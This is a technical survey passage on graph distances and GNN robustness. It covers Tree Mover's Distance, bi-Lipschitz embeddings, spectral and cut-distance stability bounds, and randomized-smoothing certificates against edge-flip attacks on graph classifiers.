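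|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 89.4 | 92.2 | 89.4 |
| PTC-MR | 65.3 | 66.5 | 64.6 |
| PROTEINS | 73.9 | 75.2 | 76.2 |
| NCI1 | 68.3 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| NCI109 | 69.5 | 82.8 | 82.2 |
| BZR | 83.8 | 84.5 | 83.5 |
| COX2 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 79.0 |

TMD is competitive with a trained network. At depth 1, however, it compares only the collections of node features and ignores all edges. Depth 1 already matches GIN on MUTAG, so TMD's high accuracy there is little evidence that the tree structure matters. The two NCI datasets are more informative, since accuracy rises by 13 to 17 points with depth. On most of the other datasets, the differences are smaller than the reported spread of 5 to 7 points.

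In a second experiment on MUTAG, Chuang and Jegelka trained GINs with different numbers of layers and compared their outputs on random pairs of molecules. The output difference correlated strongly with TMD and hardly at all with the Wasserstein Weisfeiler-Leman (WWL) distance. WWL runs an averaging form of message passing, then computes an optimal transport distance between the resulting node vectors, with each graph's total weight fixed at 1. Part of the difference between the two correlations may therefore come from graph size alone, because TMD and the sums inside a GIN both grow with the number of atoms, and WWL discards that number.

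They then deleted nodes, deleted edges and changed node features at random. The change in a three-layer network's output stayed below the line predicted from TMD, and reasonably close to it. They estimated the line's slope as the largest ratio of output change to distance in a sample of graphs, so it is not a proven constant. Random perturbations also do not test the worst case, because they may miss the edit with the highest ratio.

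The last experiments examine how accuracy falls when the test data differ from the training data. If a classifier has Lipschitz constant K, its error on the test data exceeds its error on the training data by at most 2K times the transport distance between the two collections of graphs, plus the lowest combined error that any one classifier can achieve on both. Chuang and Jegelka used the PTC data, which record whether chemicals cause cancer in male mice, female mice, male rats and female rats. They trained three-layer GINs on one group and tested them on the other three. The correlation between the loss of accuracy and the transport distance between groups was 0.712 when TMD measured the distance between individual graphs, and 0.489 when WWL did. The difference between the two correlations is uncertain because four groups give only 12 combinations of training and test data.

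The correlation with TMD was higher when the shift was in graph size. Protein graphs were sorted by number of nodes and divided into eight groups of 125. The correlation was 0.97 for networks trained on the largest graphs and 0.83 for those trained on the smallest. These results make TMD a plausible warning sign for unfamiliar data, but they provide little evidence about attacks, which change individual graphs and are chosen to do harm.

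### Lower bounds on the change in output

The stability theorem never forces a network to react, so even a constant score satisfies it. Two graphs may be far apart and belong to different classes while their outputs are almost identical. To exclude this, the output difference also needs a lower bound. An embedding E, which turns each graph into a vector, is bi-Lipschitz with respect to a distance d if there are positive constants c and C such that

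c · d(G, G′) ≤ ‖E(G) − E(G′)‖ ≤ C · d(G, G′) for all graphs G and G′.

The ratio C/c limits the distortion. At a ratio of 1, the embedding reproduces all distances up to a common scale.

Ordinary networks do badly on the lower side. Davidson and Dym give the example of two nodes whose neighbours have features {−0.01, 0.01} and {−0.02, 0.02}, which are a transport distance of 0.02 apart. Suppose the network subtracts a bias b from each feature, sets negative results to zero and sums the results. For b above 0.02 both sums are zero, and for b below −0.02 both equal −2b. If b is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the sums differ in only 2% of cases.

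Davidson and Dym measure this weakness with a Hölder exponent α. They replace c · d in the lower bound with c · d^α and average over randomly initialised weights. An exponent of 1 is the Lipschitz case, and a larger one lets the outputs of nearby graphs be much closer together than the graphs themselves. For a K-layer network that sets negative values to zero, they prove that α is at least 1 + (K + 1)/2, and with smooth activation functions it is at least 2^(K+1). For three layers, these bounds are 3 and 16. With a constant of 1, two graphs at distance 0.1 could then have outputs only 0.001 apart in the first case and 10⁻¹⁶ apart in the second, which is about the precision limit of ordinary computer arithmetic.

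Davidson and Dym built pairs of trees that exploit this effect and trained networks to tell them apart. Three rounds of the 1-WL test separate the pairs, and GIN can separate them in theory. In practice, GIN, a graph convolutional network and a graph attention network all scored 50%, the same as guessing. A network that sorts the neighbours' values instead of adding them scored 100%. They prove that this sorting network is lower-Lipschitz on average over its random weights.

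### FSW-GNN

Sverdlov, Dym and colleagues (2024), in *FSW-GNN*, obtained a two-sided bound without averaging over weights. Their network projects the neighbours' vectors onto several directions and sorts the values along each. It then treats each sorted list as a step function, measures the strength of chosen frequencies in it, and appends the number of neighbours. Unlike plain sorting, this gives a vector of fixed length for any number of neighbours. The readout works the same way.

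The theorem covers graphs with at most N nodes whose features lie in a closed, bounded region that excludes zero. With N layers and wide enough vectors, almost every choice of weights makes the embedding bi-Lipschitz under TMD. The proof fixes the edges of both graphs and varies only their features. With L1 norms, both TMD and the embedding difference are piecewise linear in the features, and both are zero exactly when the 1-WL test cannot separate the graphs. On a bounded region, two such functions differ by at most a constant factor. There are finitely many choices of edges, so one pair of constants works for all of them.

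Sverdlov and colleagues prove the same for the doubly-stochastic metric. It minimises the size of the entries of AS − SA′ over soft matchings S of the two graphs and adds a penalty for mismatched features. For the cycle and the two triangles, spreading every node's weight evenly over all six nodes makes AS equal to SA′, so this distance is also zero.

The distortion test used pairs of four-node cycles. In one graph, all nodes had the same random feature vector. The other graph had a small vector added at two opposite nodes and subtracted at the other two. Its size ranged from 1 down to one millionth, with 100 pairs for each size. The additions and subtractions cancel in a network that only sums, which makes the pairs hard to separate. FSW-GNN had considerably lower distortion than all the other networks under both distances. The test changed only features, so it didn't measure distortion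 under edge edits.

The theorem does not give values for c and C, and Sverdlov and colleagues cannot rule out that distortion grows with depth. This matters most for molecules, whose node features come from a short list of elements, so there are only finitely many graphs of a given size. Any network that separates all the graphs the 1-WL test separates is automatically bi-Lipschitz on them. FSW-GNN would stand out only by having a smaller ratio C/c, which nobody has bounded. The evidence for FSW-GNN is better on tasks in which one node's feature must reach another node far away. It was the only network in the comparison with 100% accuracy at every distance up to 15 steps, although its performance fell beyond 20.

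### Should an embedding preserve every structural difference?

A lower bound makes the embedding move under every change that the distance registers, including changes that leave the class the same, which the final classification step then has to ignore. Negishi, Gärtner and Welke (2025), in *WILTing Trees*, give reason to doubt that successful networks preserve structural distances. They trained 48 message-passing networks on each dataset and tested whether graphs with nearby embeddings belong to the same class. Training consistently increased this agreement between embeddings and classes, and networks with higher agreement were more accurate on test data, with rank correlations of about 0.7 on the molecule dataset Mutagenicity and 0.5 on the enzyme dataset ENZYMES. Agreement between embedding distances and structural distances, which do not depend on the task, did not consistently improve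 with training and did not correlate with accuracy.

To see what the embeddings respond to, Negishi and colleagues fitted a simpler distance to them. It takes the difference in how often each colour of the 1-WL test occurs in the two graphs, multiplies it by a learned weight and sums over the colours. On Mutagenicity, they could set about 95% of the weights to zero and still approximate the embedding distances better than an established distance with equal weights did. Two of the four colours with the largest weights corresponded to epoxides and aliphatic halides, groups of atoms that chemists already associate with mutations. Such a network reacts strongly to a few substructures and weakly to everything else, so its distortion is large by design under a distance like TMD, which ignores the task.

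Preserving structure is useful when the task is to estimate a structural distance. Shivottam and Mishra (2026), in *Towards Metric-Faithful Neural Graph Matching*, replaced the message-passing part of eight neural estimators of graph edit distance with FSW-GNN. On all four main datasets, the replacement lowered every estimator's average error and made its ranking of graph pairs more accurate. GraSP's average error on the AIDS dataset of molecules, for example, fell from 0.061 to 0.028. Even without training, the replacement made distances between GraSP's embeddings track edit distance better.

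Shivottam and Mishra connect the two-sided bound to edit distance. On a fixed collection of graphs, let a and b be the smallest and largest ratios of edit distance to the doubly-stochastic metric. If one pair's edit distance exceeds another's by a factor of more than (b/a) · (C/c), its embedding distance must also be larger. This requires the 1-WL test to separate all graphs in the collection, since a pair like the cycle and the triangles has edit distance 4 and metric distance 0, which makes b infinite. The constants also hold only for graphs in the collection. An attacker's perturbed graph will usually lie outside it, so the ranking guarantee does not carry over to an adversarial perturbation set.

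## Operator and cut distances in stability theory

Even without an attacker, measurement errors can add false edges to a graph, and the graph can grow after a model has been trained on it. Stability theory bounds how much such changes can affect a graph neural network's output. It treats a graph as an operator, a matrix that turns one list of node values into another, and counts two graphs as close if their operators have similar effects. *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro, 2019) addresses estimation errors and gradual changes rather than attacks, but its bound holds for every perturbation of a given size, so it also covers attacks of that size.

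### Graph filters

Let S be a symmetric matrix that represents the graph, such as the adjacency matrix, and let x hold one number per node. A graph filter computes

H(S)x = h₀x + h₁Sx + h₂S²x + …

Each multiplication by S passes values along the edges once, so the term with Sᵏ brings in information from k steps away. The coefficients h₀, h₁, h₂, … are learned, and the same ones apply to every graph. A spectral graph network alternates these filters with a simple nonlinear function applied to each number.

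An eigenvector of S is a vector that S only rescales, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. The filter multiplies that eigenvector by

h(λ) = h₀ + h₁λ + h₂λ² + …,

which is called the frequency response. The function h does not depend on the graph. The graph only determines the eigenvectors and the values of λ at which the filter evaluates h. A perturbation shifts these values and rotates the eigenvectors.

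### Relative perturbations modulo renumbering

The most direct operator distance is the smallest spectral norm of S − PS′Pᵀ over all renumberings P. For adjacency matrices, this is the structural part of the distance that Abbahaddou and colleagues used, and it equals 2 for the six-node cycle and the two triangles. Gama and colleagues object that it ignores the graph's own weights. Adding 0.1 to an edge of weight 0.1 counts as much as adding 0.1 to an edge of weight 10. They therefore write the change as a multiple of the graph itself,

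PS′Pᵀ = S + ES + SE,

and define d(S, S′) as the smallest norm of E over all renumberings P and all matrices E that satisfy this equation. If every weight grows by 1%, then E is 0.005 times the identity matrix, and the distance is 0.005 however large the weights are. Ruiz, Gama and Ribeiro (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks: Architectures, Stability and Transferability*, give a practical reason for this choice. When edge weights are correlations estimated from data, the estimation error is proportional to the true value.

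The definition suits small changes in edge weight, but it gives odd results when edges are added or removed. Deleting every edge of a graph corresponds to E = −½I, so the distance is 0.5 for any graph that has edges. The measure is also not symmetric, because the distance from an empty graph to any graph with edges is infinite. When S = 0, ES + SE is zero for every E, so no E can add an edge. With adjacency matrices, the distance from the six-node cycle to the two triangles is 1, twice the distance for deleting all six edges.

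Edge flips in small graphs are also never small on this scale. Any change that produces a non-isomorphic graph alters some entry of the adjacency matrix by 1, so the norm of E is at least 1/(2‖S‖). In a molecule where no atom has more than four neighbours, ‖S‖ is at most 4, so every such change has size at least 1/8.

### Integral Lipschitz filters

Gama and colleagues call a filter integral Lipschitz with constant C if |h(λ)| ≤ 1 everywhere and

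|h(λ₂) − h(λ₁)| ≤ C · |λ₂ − λ₁| / (|λ₁ + λ₂| / 2) for all λ₁ and λ₂.

This implies |λ · h′(λ)| ≤ C, so the response may change quickly near zero but must flatten out as λ grows. If the relative perturbation has size at most ε, then for a graph with n nodes

‖H(S) − H(S′)‖ ≤ 2C · (1 + m√n) · ε + terms of order ε².

The left side is the largest difference in output over all inputs of length 1, after the best renumbering. The number m measures how far the eigenvectors of E are from those of S. It is zero if they coincide and never exceeds 8.

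The two parts of the constant come from splitting E. The part that shares the eigenvectors of S only shifts eigenvalues. It changes the response at λ by about 2λh′(λ) times an eigenvalue of E, and the condition on the filter caps this at 2Cε. The rest of E mixes eigenvectors, and summing its effect over all n eigenvectors produces the factor √n. If E is nearly a multiple of the identity, the term with √n disappears. In that case, the edge weights all grow or all shrink, though not necessarily by the same proportion.

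For a network with L layers, F features in each hidden layer, and one input and one output feature, the bound is L · F^(L−1) times larger.

The condition rules out filters that separate large eigenvalues sharply. If the response drops from 1 to 0 between λ = 10 and λ = 10.1, C must be at least 100, while the same drop between 0.1 and 0.2 needs only C = 1.5. The first filter really is unstable, because increasing all weights by 1% moves the eigenvalue 10 to 10.1, and the filter's response to the corresponding eigenvector falls from 1 to 0.

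Ruiz and colleagues add that every filter of this kind satisfies the condition for some C if the eigenvalues stay within a fixed range. The condition therefore excludes a filter only if C has to hold for arbitrarily large eigenvalues. On a given collection of graphs, it only means that some filters need a large C.

Gama and colleagues argue that networks can avoid this limitation because nonlinear functions spread part of a signal from large eigenvalues to small ones, where stable filters can detect it. This plausibly explains why networks outperform single filters, but the theorem does not prove it, since its bound is larger for a network than for one filter.

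Gama and colleagues predicted users' ratings of *Star Wars* from a graph of 1,582 movies, with similarity of ratings as edge weights. They trained one network without a penalty on large C and another with it. The two were about equally accurate, with typical errors of 0.84 and 0.83 on a five-point scale. When the graph was rebuilt from fewer ratings, the penalised network's output changed about a tenth as much as the other's. The observed changes were far below the theoretical bounds. The test covers a prediction at one node under estimation errors, so it provides little evidence about attacks on graph classifiers, but it suggests that C is worth controlling.

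### From operator error to the degrees of edited nodes

*Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2021) expresses operator error in terms of node degrees, because a bound in terms of ‖E‖ does not show which edits are dangerous. The analysis keeps the node numbering fixed and uses the normalised Laplacian, which has 1 on the diagonal and −1/√(dᵤdᵥ) for an edge between nodes with dᵤ and dᵥ neighbours. For many filters, the output changes by at most a constant times ‖L − L′‖, where L and L′ are the Laplacians before and after the edits. The constant is 1 for the smoothing filter 1/(1 + λ).

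They then bound ‖L − L′‖ by the largest total change in any row. For node u, that total is the sum of three parts:

- 1/√(dᵤdᵥ) for each deleted edge u–v, with the old degrees;
- 1/√(d′ᵤd′ᵥ) for each inserted edge u–v, with the new degrees;
- |1/√(dᵤdᵥ) − 1/√(d′ᵤd′ᵥ)| for each edge that stays.

Edits between well-connected nodes therefore add little to the distance, and edits spread across the graph add less than edits concentrated at one node. Under degree-preserving rewiring, the third part is zero. If node u takes part in r rewirings and its neighbours have degree at least k, the row total is at most 2r/√(dᵤk).

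One rewiring turns the six-node cycle into the two triangles. All degrees are 2, so the bound is 2/√4 = 1, which is also the true value of ‖L − L′‖. This distance still overstates the change in the smoothing filter's output, which is at most 0.4 for an input of length 1. No two graphs could produce a change above 2/3, because the filter only scales eigenvectors by factors between 1/3 and 1. If the input has the same value at every node, the output does not change.

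An earlier paper, *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2020), covers networks as well as filters and notes that the operator error is at least as large as the largest change in a single entry. With the self-loops that graph convolutional networks add, deleting an edge changes an entry by 1/3 if both endpoints have two neighbours, but by only 1/100 if both have 99. Molecules have only low-degree nodes, so bounds of this type are weakest for them.

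The 2021 bound is also limited for molecules, because its final form requires every node's degree to change by less than 100%. An atom with a single neighbour violates this condition when it gains a second bond. The row totals above remain valid in that case, provided no node becomes isolated.

Kenlay and colleagues tested how loose the 2021 bounds are by changing 10% of the edges in random graphs with 100 nodes. They compared random deletions, random insertions, a mixture of the two, rewiring, a gradient-based attack, and a greedy procedure that kept the row totals as small as possible. They ran each experiment 100 times.

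The bound on ‖L − L′‖ was tightest for rewiring, fairly tight for the attack, and loose on graphs with a few hubs and many low-degree nodes. The attack caused the largest changes throughout. As the formula predicts, it chose nodes with few neighbours on graphs with hubs, and it placed its new edges next to one another on graphs where all nodes had three neighbours. The greedy procedure tended to select edges at hubs and changed the filter's output least on graphs with uneven degrees. The experiments used one fixed smoothing filter and no trained classifier.

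Operator norms also assume the worst possible node values, but an attacker who can change only edges cannot choose those values. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) instead analyzes probabilistically how the graph's structure and the correlations between node values together affect sensitivity. That should describe ordinary noise better, but an average over node values does not bound the damage to a particular graph.

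### When does a stability bound add information?

A network's outputs over all permitted graphs lie within a bounded region, and no perturbation can move the output further than the width of that region, so a stability bound above this width is useless. In *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs*, Gany, Landrier and colleagues (2026) call a stability bound informative if it is smaller than a perturbation-independent bound on this width. They applied this test to two architectures.

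For a GIN, let D be the highest degree in either graph and q = 1 + D. If the layers have Lipschitz constants λ₁ to λ_L and no bias terms, the node vectors move by at most

‖A − A′‖ · λ₁ · … · λ_L · L · q^(L−1) · ‖X‖.

The perturbation-independent bound is 2 · λ₁ · … · λ_L · q^L · ‖X‖. Dividing one by the other removes the weights and the features, so the stability bound is informative exactly when

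‖A − A′‖ < 2q / L.

For the cycle and the triangles, ‖A − A′‖ = 2 and q = 3, so the bound is informative for one or two layers but not for three.

Gany and colleagues evaluated the condition on the citation network Cora, a node-classification dataset with a maximum degree of 168, and on 20 test molecules from MUTAG, with a maximum degree of 3. The table gives the size of each perturbation and the smallest number of layers at which the bound stops being informative. The dense-core rows concern edges in the most tightly connected part of the graph, and edges with high betweenness lie on many shortest paths.

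| Deleted edges | Cora, ‖A − A′‖ | Cora, layers | MUTAG, ‖A − A′‖ | MUTAG, layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, random | 4.23 | 80 | 1.27 | 7 |
| 10%, gradient-based attack | 3.77 | 90 | 1.41 | 6 |
| 10%, dense core | 9.20 | 37 | 1.55 | 6 |
| 10%, high betweenness | 7.50 | 46 | 1.66 | 5 |
| 50%, high betweenness | 12.92 | 27 | 2.44 | 4 |

On Cora, the stability bound is comfortably smaller than the perturbation-independent bound, largely because the latter has to cover graphs in which every node has 168 neighbours, which no realistic attacker on Cora could produce. On MUTAG, the stability bound for a two-layer network under random deletion is 0.32 times the perturbation-independent bound. Since the perturbation-independent bound is twice the largest possible output norm, the stability bound still allows the node vectors to move by 64% of that norm.

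The attack row matters most for robustness. On Cora, the perturbation designed to spoil predictions had the smallest operator norm of all. Kenlay and colleagues found the opposite, but their attack had a different target and they used a normalised matrix, which gives large weight to edits at low-degree nodes. With the raw adjacency matrix, the norm depends mainly on how many edits share a node. An operator budget therefore depends heavily on the choice of matrix, and a perturbation with a small norm can still do harm.

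The second architecture is the graph attention network (GAT), in its original version with one attention head. Here the bound is never informative. Flipping one edge changes two matrix entries, so the root of the summed squares of A − A′ is at least √2. With n nodes, a layer whose weight matrix has norm w, and node features of length at most b, the one-layer bound is then at least

√2 · √(2n) · w · b = 2√n · w · b,

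which is exactly the perturbation-independent bound. More layers only add to it. The proof assumes that a node's attention weights change as much as they possibly can whenever its set of neighbours changes, even if the new neighbour receives almost no attention. The negative result therefore concerns this method of proof and is no evidence that attention networks are less stable than GINs. Gany and colleagues propose to measure the attention that the inserted or deleted neighbours actually receive.

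The same test applies to the theorem of Gama and colleagues. With filters bounded by 1 and a nonlinear function that maps zero to zero, the first-order bound is informative only if C · L · (1 + m√n) · ε < 1. For a two-layer network on a 17-atom molecule, with the smallest possible ε of 1/8 and the worst case m = 8, C must be below 0.12. The response of such a filter can change by only about 0.14 between the eigenvalues 1 and 4. If the eigenvectors coincided, the bound would be informative for any C below 4.

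### Cut norm and cut distance

Operator norms look for the worst list of node values. The cut norm looks for the worst pair of node groups:

‖A − A′‖_cut = (1/n²) · max over groups U and T of |Σ (Aᵤᵥ − A′ᵤᵥ)|, summed over u in U and v in T.

The cut norm compares how many edges run between node sets U and T in the two graphs. Edge insertions and deletions between the same two sets cancel, so the difference between two graphs can have a small cut norm even when many edges differ.

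The cut distance also does not depend on how the nodes are numbered or how many there are. To compare graphs of different sizes, one divides the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal pieces, one for each node, and draws the adjacency matrix as a function W(x, y) on the unit square. This function is a graphon, meaning a symmetric function on the unit square with values between 0 and 1. A general graphon describes a graph with a continuum of nodes, and W(x, y) can be read as the probability of an edge between x and y. The cut distance between two graphons W and W′ is the smallest cut norm of W − W′ over all rearrangements of the interval that preserve length. *Attention Graphons* (Deberaldini Netto, Eliasof and Ruiz, 2026) uses the cut norm when the correspondence between nodes is known and the cut distance otherwise.

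*A graphon-signal analysis of graph neural networks* (Levie, 2023) extended the cut distance to graphs with node features. It added a second term for the difference between features, and the same rearrangement must align both edges and features. Levie criticised the usual matrix distance because it places graphs with different numbers of nodes far apart, although adding one node to a large graph hardly affects most networks.

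His main result concerns networks that divide each sum over neighbours by n and average over the nodes at the end. Such a network is Lipschitz with respect to the cut distance if its layer functions are Lipschitz. According to *Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs* (2024), the network's Lipschitz constant depends only on the number of layers and the Lipschitz constants of the layer functions, so the same constant holds for graphs of all sizes. *A Note on Graphon-Signal Analysis of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the framework to graphs with several features per node and to directed graphs, such as the control-flow graphs of programs.

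Dividing by n is essential for stability under the cut distance. Replacing each node of the six-node cycle with two copies, and joining the copies of neighbouring nodes, gives a graph with 12 nodes and 24 edges. It has the same graphon as the cycle, so the cut distance between them is zero. If the copies keep their features, a network that divides by n gives the same output for both graphs. A GIN does not, because every node now has four neighbours instead of two, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant under the cut distance. If a threat model used the cut distance, an attacker could double a graph without using any of the perturbation budget.

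### The cut distance between the cycle and the triangles

With the numbering used so far, turning the cycle into the triangles deletes edges 3–4 and 6–1 and inserts 1–3 and 4–6. For U = T = {1, 3}, the only changed edge inside the group is the inserted edge 1–3, which contributes two matrix entries, so the sum is 2. No other pair of groups gives a larger sum, because every node involved gains one edge and loses one. The cut norm is therefore 2/36 = 1/18, or about 0.056, and the cut distance is at most that.

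Four flips without cancellation would give 8/36, four times as much. Deleting one edge from the cycle also gives 2/36, so this deletion and the split into two triangles have the same cut norm.

The cut distance between the pair, however, is positive. The triangle density of a graph is the share of ordered node triples, with repetition allowed, that form a triangle. By a standard result on graph limits, the triangle densities of two graphs differ by at most three times their cut distance. The density is 0 for the cycle and 12/216 for the triangles, so the distance is at least 1/54. The cut distance thus separates two graphs that no message-passing network can distinguish when all features are equal.

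### One edge in a large graph

Flipping one edge changes two entries of the n × n adjacency matrix, so the perturbation has a cut norm of exactly 2/n², and Δ flips have a cut norm of at most 2Δ/n². For a fixed number of flips, this bound approaches zero as the graph grows. Three flips give at most 0.021 in a graph with 17 nodes and at most 0.000006 in a graph with 1,000 nodes.

If a network has Lipschitz constant K under the cut distance and a margin g, no attack with fewer than g · n² / (2K) flips can succeed. With K = 10 and g = 0.1, the threshold is 1.4 flips at 17 nodes and 5,000 flips at 1,000 nodes. A 1,000-node graph may have fewer than 5,000 edges, in which case an attacker could delete all of them without changing the prediction. The guarantee is then correct, but it mainly shows that the classifier barely uses the edges.

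Changing a one-dimensional feature of one node by 1 moves the cut norm by 1/n, which is n/2 times the effect of an edge flip. In a 1,000-node graph, one such change counts as much as 500 flips.

Researchers developed this theory to explain how networks generalise from one collection of graphs to another, and a coarse distance is useful for that purpose. Levie proves that every graph is within a permitted error ε of some graphon made of equal blocks, and that the number of blocks depends only on ε. His formula gives at least 2^(2/ε²) blocks, and the number exceeds 2⁶⁴⁸ for an error of 1/18. The result is valuable for studying graph limits but has no practical use for molecules.

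*When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between a model's outputs on two graphs by the difference between the graphons that generated them, plus a sampling error for each graph. Under smoothness assumptions, the sampling error in operator norm is of order √(log n / n), which is about 0.08 for 1,000 nodes before constants. Flipping one edge changes the corresponding operator by only 1/n, or 0.001, so a single-edge attack is smaller than the variation the theory allows between two ordinary samples.

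Ignoring how the nodes are numbered makes the bounds looser still. Deberaldini Netto and colleagues bound how much the distance between a sampled graph and its graphon varies from sample to sample. Their bound shrinks like 1/log n under the cut distance with no assumption on the graphon, and like 1/n for smooth graphons with aligned nodes. They describe the 1/log n rate as too slow to be useful in practice.

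### Sparse graphs need other limits

Most real graphs are sparse, meaning that their average degree d stays roughly constant as the number of nodes n grows. The adjacency matrix has nd ones among its n² entries, so its cut norm is d/n. With 1,000 nodes and an average degree of 4, the graph is 0.004 away from the graph with no edges. Any two such graphs are also within 0.004 of each other, whatever their structure. As n grows with d fixed, they all converge to the zero graphon.

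*A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (2026) traces the same problem to how the network scales its sums over neighbours. If each node has few neighbours and divides its sum by the number of nodes n, the result is close to zero, so the network returns nearly the same output for all large sparse graphs. Unscaled sums avoid this but grow without limit as dense graphs get larger.

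The paper replaces graphons with graphops. A graphop is a symmetric operator on functions of the nodes that maps non-negative functions to non-negative functions. It does not need a value W(x, y) for each pair of nodes, so it can represent a limit in which every node keeps only a few neighbours. The action metric compares two graphops by the joint distributions of a function's values before and after the operator acts on it. The adjacency matrix of a long cycle maps the constant function 1 to 2 at every node, while that of the empty graph maps it to 0, so the two graphs no longer have the same limit.

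For a subclass with bounded operators, the paper proves that message-passing networks with plain or normalised sums are Lipschitz in the action metric. This single result covers sparse and dense graphs of all sizes, so it extends the theory to sparse graphs. However, the distance that a fixed number of edge flips can cause still shrinks as the graph grows. One flip changes the operator's output at only two of the n nodes, so it moves these distributions by at most about 2/n instead of 2/n².

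### Using the bounds against an attacker

An upper bound on the output change applies to every attack of the given size, and it certifies a prediction if it is smaller than the margin. The six-node cycle shows how often the bound is too large to do so. With all features equal to 1 and a summing readout, the two-layer network that adds each node's value to those of its neighbours gives the cycle a score of 54. If the network returns "toxic" for scores above 30, the margin is 24.

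Deleting one edge lowers the score to 44 but does not change the prediction. Under the GIN bound of Gany and colleagues, the node vectors can change by up to 6√6, or about 14.7. Summing over six nodes can multiply this by √6, so the score could change by up to 36. This exceeds the margin, so the bound cannot certify the prediction. The Tree Mover's Distance gives a bound of exactly 10 for the same deletion, which is small enough to certify it.

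The contrast is greater for the two triangles, where the operator bound allows a change of 72, more than the score itself, while the Tree Mover's Distance and the true change are both zero. The cut distance gives no guarantee for this network because an unnormalised sum has no finite constant. None of these failures indicates that an attack exists. The operator bound is loose here because it allows for the worst node values at every layer, although the features in this example are all the same.

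## What can be certified under each threat model

A Lipschitz bound gives certificates under its own distance, but they can be weak, as in the six-node cycle example. Most certificates for graph classifiers come from other proof methods. Each method bounds the effect of a single edit, and that bound determines how the certificate measures a perturbation. The distance in a published guarantee therefore often depends more on what the proof could handle than on what an attacker would do.

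### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a vote over noisy copies of the input. Gao, Hu and Gong (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Classification against Topology Attack with Randomized Smoothing*, flip every node pair of a graph independently with the same probability p and pass the result to a base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier predicts most often over the noisy copies.

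Suppose p = 0.2, the base classifier predicts "harmless" for 90% of the noisy copies of G, and an attacker inserts one edge to produce G′. The changed pair has no edge in 80% of G's copies and has one in the other 20%. For copies of G′, these shares are reversed. The certificate has to hold for every base classifier with a 90% vote on G, including the least favourable one. That classifier predicts "harmless" for all copies without the edge and for half of those with it. It therefore predicts "harmless" for 80% + 10% = 90% of G's copies, but for only 20% + 40% = 60% of the copies of G′. Since 60% is still a majority, no single flip can change the prediction.

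With two changed pairs, the same reasoning guarantees only 30%. At p = 0.2, certifying a prediction against one changed pair requires a vote above 87.5%. The threshold rises to 96.9% for two changed pairs and 99.2% for three. More noise lowers these thresholds, to 66.7% for one changed pair at p = 0.4, but it also makes the base classifier's task harder.

The calculation depends only on the number of node pairs that differ between G and G′. The noise acts identically on all the pairs where the two graphs agree and flips every other pair with the same probability, so it does not matter which pairs the attacker chose. The method therefore certifies a count of changed edges.

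Nobody can compute the vote exactly for graphs of realistic size, so the certificate relies on a lower confidence limit from random samples and has a small chance of being wrong. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, accept a 1% chance of error and use a million noisy copies for each graph they certify.

### Separate radii for insertions and deletions

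Flipping existing and missing edges with equal probability can add far more random edges to a sparse graph than it has real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that a flip probability of just 1% gives each node of the citation network Cora-ML about 28 random neighbours, compared with an average of six real ones. They therefore use sparsity-aware noise, which deletes each existing edge with probability p₋ and inserts each missing edge with a usually smaller probability p₊. The certificate has two radii and covers every combination of up to rₐ insertions and r_d deletions. Computing it involves sorting the noisy copies into rₐ + r_d + 1 groups, regardless of the graph's size.

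For graph classification, they trained a Graph Isomorphism Network on MUTAG with p₊ = 0.2 and p₋ = 0.4, and certified a large share of the molecules against both edge insertions and deletions. At these probabilities, certifying against one deletion requires a vote above 75%, and certifying against one insertion requires a vote above 83.3%. Turning the six-node cycle into the two triangles takes two insertions and two deletions, so certifying against this change requires a vote above 94.9%.

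The noisy copies hardly look like molecules. A molecule with 17 atoms and 18 bonds keeps about 11 of its bonds on average and gains about 24 false ones. But the noise does not change the atoms, and the Tree Mover's Distance experiments showed that atom types alone are enough to classify MUTAG well. The certified share may therefore depend little on robust use of the graph structure.

Adding and deleting features with different probabilities has a large effect on the certified radii. In a node-classification test with perturbed features, flipping each feature with probability 0.1 gave an average certified radius of 2.03. With an addition probability of p₊ = 0.01 and a deletion probability of p₋ = 0.8, the averages rose to 12.65 deletions and 4.94 insertions. Noise that only deletes, with p₋ = 0.8, gave 18.66 deletions but 2.14 insertions.

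Deletion-only noise of this strength cannot certify more than three insertions. A noisy copy of G′ could also have come from G only if the noise deleted every inserted edge. With four inserted edges, this happens 41% of the time, so a base classifier could assign the other 59% of copies to a different class.

### Different noise for different parts of a graph

In many tasks, some node pairs matter more than others. *Structure-Aware Robustness Certificates for Graph Classification* (Osselin, Kenlay and Dong, 2023) lets the user divide the node pairs into regions beforehand and choose a flip probability for each. The certificate then has one radius per region.

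If the noise flips a changed pair with probability p, a noisy copy that agrees with G at that pair is (1 − p)/p times as likely to come from G as from G′. This factor is 49 at p = 0.02 but only 1.2 at p = 0.45, so changing a pair in a region with little noise uses up far more of the guarantee than changing one in a noisy region.

One experiment used synthetic graphs with two parts of ten nodes each, joined by a single edge. The first part is a cycle in one class and a complete graph in the other, while the second part is random. Flip probabilities of 0.02 in the first part and 0.45 in the second certified all 100 test graphs against one flip in the first part combined with 45 in the second. This covers every possible change to the second part, which has only 45 node pairs. Using the same flip probability in both parts could certify the whole test set against only one flip.

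Comparing 46 flips with one overstates the gain. The unequal noise skips the 100 pairs between the two parts, so the larger guarantee does not cover any change to them. The guarantee from equal noise covers a single flip anywhere, so neither perturbation set contains the other. The user also has to know which part determines the class, which is easy only when the user built the data.

To compare their method with sparsity-aware noise on MUTAG, Osselin and colleagues put each molecule's existing edges in one region and all other node pairs in another. Only their method certified any test molecules at five combinations of radii, and only the sparsity-aware method did at two others. The test set was a tenth of MUTAG, or about 19 molecules, so these results are weak evidence for preferring either method.

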